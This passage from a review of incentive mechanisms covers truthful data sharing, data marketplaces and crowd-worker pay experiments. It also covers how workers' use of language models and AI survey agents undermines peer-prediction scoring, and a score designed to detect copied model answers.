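Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare whole distributions instead. The designer draws one reading at random from the other contributors, say 3.1, and finds the share of their remaining readings that are 3.1 or lower. The designer calculates the best prediction of that share from Ann's submission, and her loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual share. Because the calculation makes the best use of real data, she cannot lower her expected loss by altering or inventing readings.

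If the designer knows the prior probability of each possible distribution, honesty is an exact equilibrium, and more real data strictly lowers a contributor's expected loss as long as each new reading is informative. With 20 honest readings from Ann and 480 from others, her expected loss is at most about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler version doesn't need the prior, but honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium. Contributors may gain by lying, though the possible gain shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

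Clinton, Zeng and colleagues also tested contributors who padded real text and image datasets with output from language models and image generators. These contributors had larger losses than honest ones.

All of these schemes rely on contributors playing their equilibrium strategies. If Ann takes her two readings as planned but everyone else invents theirs, her error is 0.5, whereas working alone would have given her a penalty of 0.2. There is also a second equilibrium in which everyone works alone and submits junk, because nobody gains by being the first to share.

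Contributors have less reason to collude here than under Cai and colleagues' payments, where workers could all report 50 and collect the money. Contributors rewarded only with data would gain nothing by agreeing on a made-up number. They could still all add the same secret constant to their readings and subtract it from their estimates. That equilibrium is just as good for them, but it would mislead any outsider who used the data.

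### Unequal costs and fair shares

The models so far assume that every reading costs the same. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows costs to differ and lets the group estimate several quantities at once. A hospital could then trade data on a disease common in its area for data on one that is rare there.

In their example, three contributors estimate one mean from readings with a variance of 100. A reading costs the first contributor 0.033, the second 0.066 and the third 0.1. The table compares working alone with several ways to divide the work, assuming everyone does as asked and shares all their data.

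| Plan | Readings by each | Penalty of each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63, 5.14, 6.32 | 15.1 |
| Lowest total | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19, 1.05, 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Lowest total with nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63, 1.72, 1.28 | 6.6 |
| Equal penalties | 41, 21, 14 | 2.69, 2.69, 2.69 | 8.1 |
| Nash bargaining | 35, 23, 16 | 2.50, 2.89, 2.92 | 8.3 |

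The plan with the lowest total leaves the first contributor worse off than working alone, so that person would refuse it. Clinton, Chen and colleagues therefore compare their mechanism with the plan in the third row, which still gives all the benefit to the other two. Nash bargaining, a standard way to divide the gains from cooperation, maximizes the product of the three people's improvements over working alone.

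To enforce a plan, the mechanism again adds noise according to how much a contributor's data disagrees with the others' data. This check requires enough data from the others, who may have too little if the contributor with the lowest collection costs collects nearly everything. The mechanism therefore changes the plan before enforcing it. If a contributor's penalty from working alone on a quantity would be at most four times their penalty under the plan, they have to work alone on it, and some of the others may have to collect more than planned.

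Clinton, Chen and colleagues prove that following the changed plan is an equilibrium and that nobody does worse than they would working alone. With m contributors, the total penalty is at most √m times the total under the best plan that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. The factor is at most 8 if, for each quantity separately, the plan makes sharing at least as good for everyone as working alone, which is always true when there is only one quantity. The factor of 8 also applies to each person's penalty under a fairer plan that meets this condition.

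A factor of 8 is compatible with very little sharing. In the three-person example, the rules turn the third row into a plan where the first two contributors take 55 and 39 readings and use only their own, while the third takes none and receives both sets. The total penalty is 9.8. If the designer starts from equal penalties, all three work alone.

The weaker factor of √m applies when people specialize, which is when trading data could help most. For some costs, no equilibrium of any mechanism can improve on this factor by more than a constant. If only one hospital can measure some quantity, nobody else has data to check its readings against, and the group can rely only on what the hospital would collect for its own use.

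Clinton, Chen and colleagues also prove that large gains require trust in the other contributors. Suppose a mechanism guarantees that taking part is never worse than working alone, whatever the others do. If the others contribute nothing, a contributor can do as well as they would alone only by taking as many readings as they would alone. Taking those readings accounts for half of the penalty for working alone, so every contributor always bears at least that half. The same limit applies if honesty must be a dominant strategy. With 25 equal contributors, each would have a penalty of at least 0.1, compared with 0.074 in the equilibrium of Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy's mechanism.

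Fairness can also mean that people who contribute more get more. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, measure how much a dataset improves a model's predictions on a hidden test set. They base rewards on measures such as the Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor's data adds across all the orders in which the contributors could join. Data that duplicates other people's therefore earns less than equally good data that nobody else has.

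Honesty is an equilibrium if everyone agrees on the model and the prior and believes the others are honest. The test set has to stay hidden from contributors, who could otherwise drop whatever data did not suit it. Each contributor must also be unable to submit several datasets under different names.

### When buyers pay for the data

Many people who want an estimate have no data to trade. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* adds buyers and a broker, who uses the buyers' money to pay the contributors. The broker sells datasets of different sizes, priced so that no buyer would prefer another buyer's dataset and price.

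If contributors were honest, the broker would order all the data from the cheapest one. But a lone contributor could invent the data, and the broker would have nothing to compare it with. The same argument rules out any useful mechanism with dominant strategies, because a contributor's best choice would have to remain best even when nobody else collected data.

The broker needs only two contributors, and the second has to supply only one reading. Suppose the broker wants 100 readings with a variance of 1. Each reading costs the cheapest contributor 1 cent to collect and the next cheapest 2 cents. The cheapest contributor collects 99 and the other collects 1. Compared with what it would earn if contributors were honest, the broker loses only the 1-cent difference in cost. No equilibrium of any mechanism can make more profit than that, and this one comes as close to that limit as the broker's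 method for setting prices allows.

Each contributor receives their costs, a share of the profit and an adjustment that averages zero:

d × (expected squared gap − actual squared gap)

The gap is the difference between the two contributors' averages, and d = cost per reading × (number of readings)² / variance. Cai and colleagues use the same payment in a different setting. For the first contributor, d is about 98. Taking 50 readings and inventing the other 49 would save 49 cents but raise the expected deduction by 97 cents.

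The guarantee holds on average, but individual payments can be extreme. The second contributor's single reading is so noisy that the first contributor's pay has a standard deviation of about 140 dollars, for work that costs 99 cents. Without a share of the profit, the first contributor would owe money almost a third of the time.

The buyers' prices change to offset these swings, so the broker's accounts always balance. With ten buyers, each price would have a standard deviation of about 14 dollars, even though the model assumes that no estimate is worth more than 1 dollar to anyone. Ordering 10 readings from the second contributor and 90 from the first would cut the standard deviation of the first contributor's pay to about 13 dollars and cost only 9 cents more.

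Knowing the variance also matters far more here than when contributors simply share data. If the true variance were 10% higher than the broker assumed, the first contributor would lose about $9.90 on average, ten times the cost of the readings, before counting any share of the profit.

Money also makes collusion attractive again. If both contributors reported the same number without measuring anything, the gap would be zero, and the buyers would together pay about 99 dollars more than they expected for worthless data. This is also an equilibrium for the contributors, and buyers are guaranteed not to lose by taking part only when contributors are honest.

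According to the marketplace paper, two contributors should be enough for other learning tasks as well, though the second would have to provide more readings when the model has more parameters. The paper also assumes that everyone knows each contributor's cost and what accuracy is worth to each buyer. If a broker had to ask for the costs, contributors would again have a reason to overstate them.

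## How real crowd workers respond to pay

The payments described so far work only if people put in more effort when accuracy pays better and answer honestly when honesty pays best. Researchers have tested both assumptions on workers, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where a requester can hire a thousand people for a task that takes a few minutes.

### Higher flat pay

In an early test in 2009, described in The Pennsylvania Gazette, Mason and Watts paid people at one of three levels to put jumbled traffic-camera images, shot two seconds apart, back in order. People who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better. Their explanation was that better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay did not motivate them. This supports the usual assumption that a flat fee affects whether people take part but not how carefully they work.

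Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They offered 1,000 MTurk workers a base payment of 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 inserted spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would also receive a dollar whatever they did, and others that they would receive it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The unconditional bonus therefore cost about 77 cents per extra mistake found, while the conditional bonus cost about 36 cents because many workers did not earn it.

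The unconditional dollar probably helped because workers on MTurk can lose even flat pay. A requester can reject poor work, and the worker then gets nothing and a lower approval rating. Ho and colleagues told half of the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. This guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar. Workers seem to guess how good their work has to be, and they take more care when they have more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this because their tasks were easy or their instructions made the required standard clear.

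Cai and colleagues' model has no such threat of rejection, so it understates what a flat fee can achieve on a site like MTurk. But the threat works only while workers believe the requester can recognize poor work.

Gratitude is another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on oDesk, a site for longer jobs, in which people hired at 3 dollars an hour and then raised to 4 did better work than people promised 4 from the start. To test this on MTurk, they assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes for a task of spotting differences between images. A surprise dollar on top of 50 cents worked about as well as 1.50 dollars announced beforehand. The oDesk jobs lasted three hours and the MTurk task about nine minutes, so both results may be right.

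### When bonuses raise quality

Ho and colleagues offered a 1-dollar bonus for good work on four kinds of task, always on top of 50 cents.

| Task | Workers | Standard for the bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000, across six payment schemes | 75% of the mistakes others found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800, across four payment schemes | 80% of pairs right | More right answers than under any other scheme |
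| Copying out handwriting | 220 | 90% of words right | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No significant effect |

In the first two tasks, workers who took longer did better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in one task and 0.17 more pairs judged correctly in the other. In the remaining two tasks, time and quality were unrelated. Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75.4% of the spoken words correctly, but trying harder apparently does not help much with an unfamiliar accent.

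The assumption that effort reduces error therefore holds only for some tasks. Ho and colleagues suggest that requesters check beforehand whether slower workers do better. This check is useful but imperfect, because conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate for reasons a bonus would not change.

The size of the bonus matters too. In a proofreading experiment with 451 workers, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while bonuses of 50 cents and 1 dollar helped. Workers found 1.4 more mistakes on average for each additional dollar, though the gains leveled off as the bonus grew. These results may explain why Shaw and colleagues found little benefit from 3-cent bonuses on a 30-cent task. They may also explain why Yin and colleagues saw no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents on a 1-cent task, since even 4 cents was large compared with the base pay.

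But workers respond less precisely to the terms of a bonus than the models assume. In another experiment, with 585 workers, some had to find 5 mistakes to earn the dollar and others had to find 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two standards were nearly the same, but the second group found 1.9 more mistakes on average. Workers in that group did not know the total and may have aimed too high to be safe. Cai and colleagues' payment produces the right effort only if workers know how a little more care would change their expected pay.

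In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) pay people who label training data for language models a bonus if they pass a statistical test on a sample of their work. The test uses "golden questions", to which the buyer already knows the answers. According to their theory, these questions should have very certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional checks that instruct people to pick a particular answer.

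All of these experiments were short. *Double or Nothing* (2014), which tests another payment rule on MTurk, warns that people who do only a handful of tasks under a rule, for a few dollars, will not fully understand it. Workers who depend on a rule for their income have more reason to study it and to look for ways around it.

### Peer prediction with real players

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested whether people settle on the honest equilibrium when their pay depends on each other's answers. They recruited 1,988 MTurk workers for 861 games. In each round, players secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other type 70%. Each player then claimed to have one of the two candies. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable and that nobody could check it.

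Players received $1 plus their average reward over 20 or 30 rounds. Under two of the payment rules, they played in groups of three, and each player's reward depended on the claim of one other player, chosen at random. Under two others, they played in groups of four, and each player's reward depended on the claims of all three other players. The table gives rewards per round in dollars.

| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in the honest equilibrium |
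|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with M&M's worth more | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Agreement, with both candies worth the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Four players, identical claims pay badly | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The results under the first two rules confirm the theorists' worry about paying for simple agreement. Many players found a claim they could all repeat, even though they could not talk to each other. Under the second rule, both candies paid the same, and players tended to settle on the one they received slightly more often.

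The results for the fourth rule are harder to reconcile with the theory. Part of Dasgupta and Ghosh's argument for their own payment is that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty. Under the fourth rule, honesty also paid much better than identical claims, yet no game settled on honesty, and only 16% of players were honest throughout. One reason may be that the rule also rewarded some patterns that are not equilibria. If three players claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears, their average reward is 1.15. Players averaged 0.57, slightly more than they would have if everyone had been honest.

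In a fifth version of the game, people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round, and two thirds were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no effort. These players also did not see anyone else's claims, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pay. The experiment also leaves out the problem that Dasgupta and Ghosh set out to solve, since players learned their candy without effort. Unlike the candy players, a worker paid a flat fee to check a thousand images has a reason to guess, because guessing saves effort.

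Other tests have produced conflicting results. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison of many incentive schemes. Two schemes raised performance by almost half a correct answer, from 2.08 without incentives. One punished workers for disagreeing with others, and the other, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Gao and colleagues also mention a survey by John and colleagues in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum rewarded honesty. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling site and found that the two could achieve similar results.

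*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of experiments, describes a 2020 trial on long-term forecasting in which one group's rewards depended partly on a score derived from Dasgupta and Ghosh's. All the groups recruited through MTurk made larger errors on average than random guessing would have produced, so the trial provides little evidence about which payment is best.

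The difference may come from what people learned about the rules. Workers in Shaw and colleagues' experiment read a description of the truth serum, while Gao and colleagues' players had a table of payoffs and many rounds in which to exploit it. If that explains the difference, peer prediction would work better on people who trust a statement that honesty pays than on people who have time to test it.

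### How many workers use language models

Workers can use a language model to get an answer with little effort, and that answer is often better than a guess. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and their colleagues report experiments from 2023 on Prolific, a site that specializes in research participants. They asked 161 workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on model output, they estimated that about a third of the workers had used a language model.

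Later measurements of language model use vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded their copying and pasting. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted text at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using one. In the standard five-minute version, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

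These samples are small. The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure includes people who said they had used a model, some of whom may have been clicking at random. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some of them worked together.

The task may explain much of the difference between a third and 8% on Prolific, since summarizing a medical abstract is much harder than giving an opinion about drones. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users reported by TechRound, nearly a third said they had used AI for at least some answers, but the rate in any one short survey could still be much lower.

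Some software can complete a survey without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and reports that automated respondents made up 11–16% of the MTurk samples and at most 1% of the others. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the flagged answers were so inconsistent that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Differences in the quality of human respondents across platforms mattered several times more than either automated respondents or help from language models.

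Prolific's researchers ran this study, as its chief executive, Bradley, notes in an open letter. The company has an interest in the answer. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Hurried online workers may fail such tests more often than people under supervision, so not every failure is an agent. But this effect would have to be large to reconcile the two studies.

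### Making cheap answers harder to use

Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team ran a second experiment, with 720 workers, to try to discourage the use of language models. Asking people directly not to use one and showing the abstract as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people out of 50 to none with a similar request, but the difference could easily be chance.

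On MTurk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting instead. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The theory of hidden effort predicts this result. Blocking copying and pasting made it harder to submit a model's answer but gave workers no reason to write a careful one, so some found another way to answer with little effort.

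Detecting AI use could give workers that reason if it affected their pay. Prolific offers a check that looks for copying, switching between tabs and similar behaviour. By its own figures, 98.7% of the answers it flags involve AI, and it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones. Blocking copying and pasting makes such detection harder because it removes one of the main clues.

Xu and Malkin also tested three commercial AI agents in February 2026. The agents completed the survey in 63 of 270 attempts and disclosed in 61 of those that the answers came from AI. Asking about AI use is therefore worthwhile for now, but a worker who wanted to hide an agent could switch agents or tell the agent to answer differently.

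### What a shared model does to the payments

Language models weaken the link between effort and apparent quality. In Veselovsky and Ribeiro's data, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of the important keywords, compared with 31.2% for human ones. A buyer who based pay on the share of keywords kept would, on average, have paid more to workers who used a model.

How much effort the models save is less clear. Workers who admitted using one in the summarizing task spent 21.9% less time on it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been doing something else at the same time. Time spent is therefore no longer good evidence of care.

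Using models also makes workers' errors more alike. Both studies found that suspected model answers resembled each other more than human answers did. Averages and majority votes work because independent errors partly cancel. Three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If all three copy the same answer from a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. As with other collusion, Liu and Chen's formula would put these workers' accuracy at 100%.

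In a survey, the problem is bias. Suppose the true share of yes answers is 40%, and a fifth of the sample pastes answers from a model that always outputs yes. The estimate rises to 52%, and a larger sample does not reduce the bias. Roth and Schoenebeck's weights cannot correct it either, because they adjust for who sells their data, not for the answers they give.

Workers who use the same model also undermine peer prediction. When half the images are clean and careful workers are right 80% of the time, two careful workers average 0.18 on Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Two workers who copy the same model's answers score 0.5 without communicating, as much as workers who secretly agree on their answers.

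A worker can gain by copying the model's answers even if no one else does. If the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, a copier paired with a careful worker scores 0.24, more than an honest worker would. Honest effort is then no longer an equilibrium. Copying violates Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumption that a worker who makes no effort learns nothing about the task.

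### Paying for what the model does not know

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a score that allows for this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The buyer first asks a language model the same questions. The buyer then estimates chance agreement by comparing answers only across questions to which the model gave the same answer, and subtracts it.

Suppose the model in the example above is right 80% of the time. Two copiers both say "clean" for every image the model calls clean. They match as often on different images as on the same image, so their score falls from 0.5 to 0. Careful workers still agree with each other about which of these images the model got wrong, so their score falls only from 0.18 to 0.115.

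Real models can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on two sets of human judgements, one about offensive comments and the other about which of two chatbot answers was better. Two sets of answers from the same model were still related after the buyer accounted for a third. But when the buyer used the same model as the copiers, people's answers were generally more closely related to each other than to the copiers' answers. The score favours honest work over simple copying only if this is true.

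To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real workers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. An uninformative score would give 0.50. The ordinary score extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's score to questions with more than two answers.

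| Judgement | Ordinary score, average | Ordinary score, level exceeded in 90% of trials | New score, average | New score, level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The improvement was small for the first three judgements and large for the last. Having the model answer half of the questions was usually enough to beat the ordinary score. Some honest workers still scored below the average cheater, so a buyer who withheld pay based on this score alone would unfairly punish some of them.

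Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score detects cheating, but they did not pay anyone according to it, so the test does not show how workers would respond to such pay. It also covers only simple cheating. A worker who looks at each image and then combines their own opinion with the model's can sometimes score higher than an honest worker. The buyer also has to guess which model workers use. When the buyer's model differed from the one workers copied, much more of the relationship between the copied answers and human ones often remained. The five models in the test are also far weaker than those available to workers in late 2026.

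Better models make this kind of payment more expensive. In the image example, covering 10 cents of effort takes a bonus of 56 cents per point under the ordinary score and 87 cents under the new one. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would leave few mistakes for careful workers to agree on, and the bonus would have to be about $2.92. A buyer who wanted people's own opinions would have to pay that higher price, though using the model directly would be better for anyone who only wanted correct labels.
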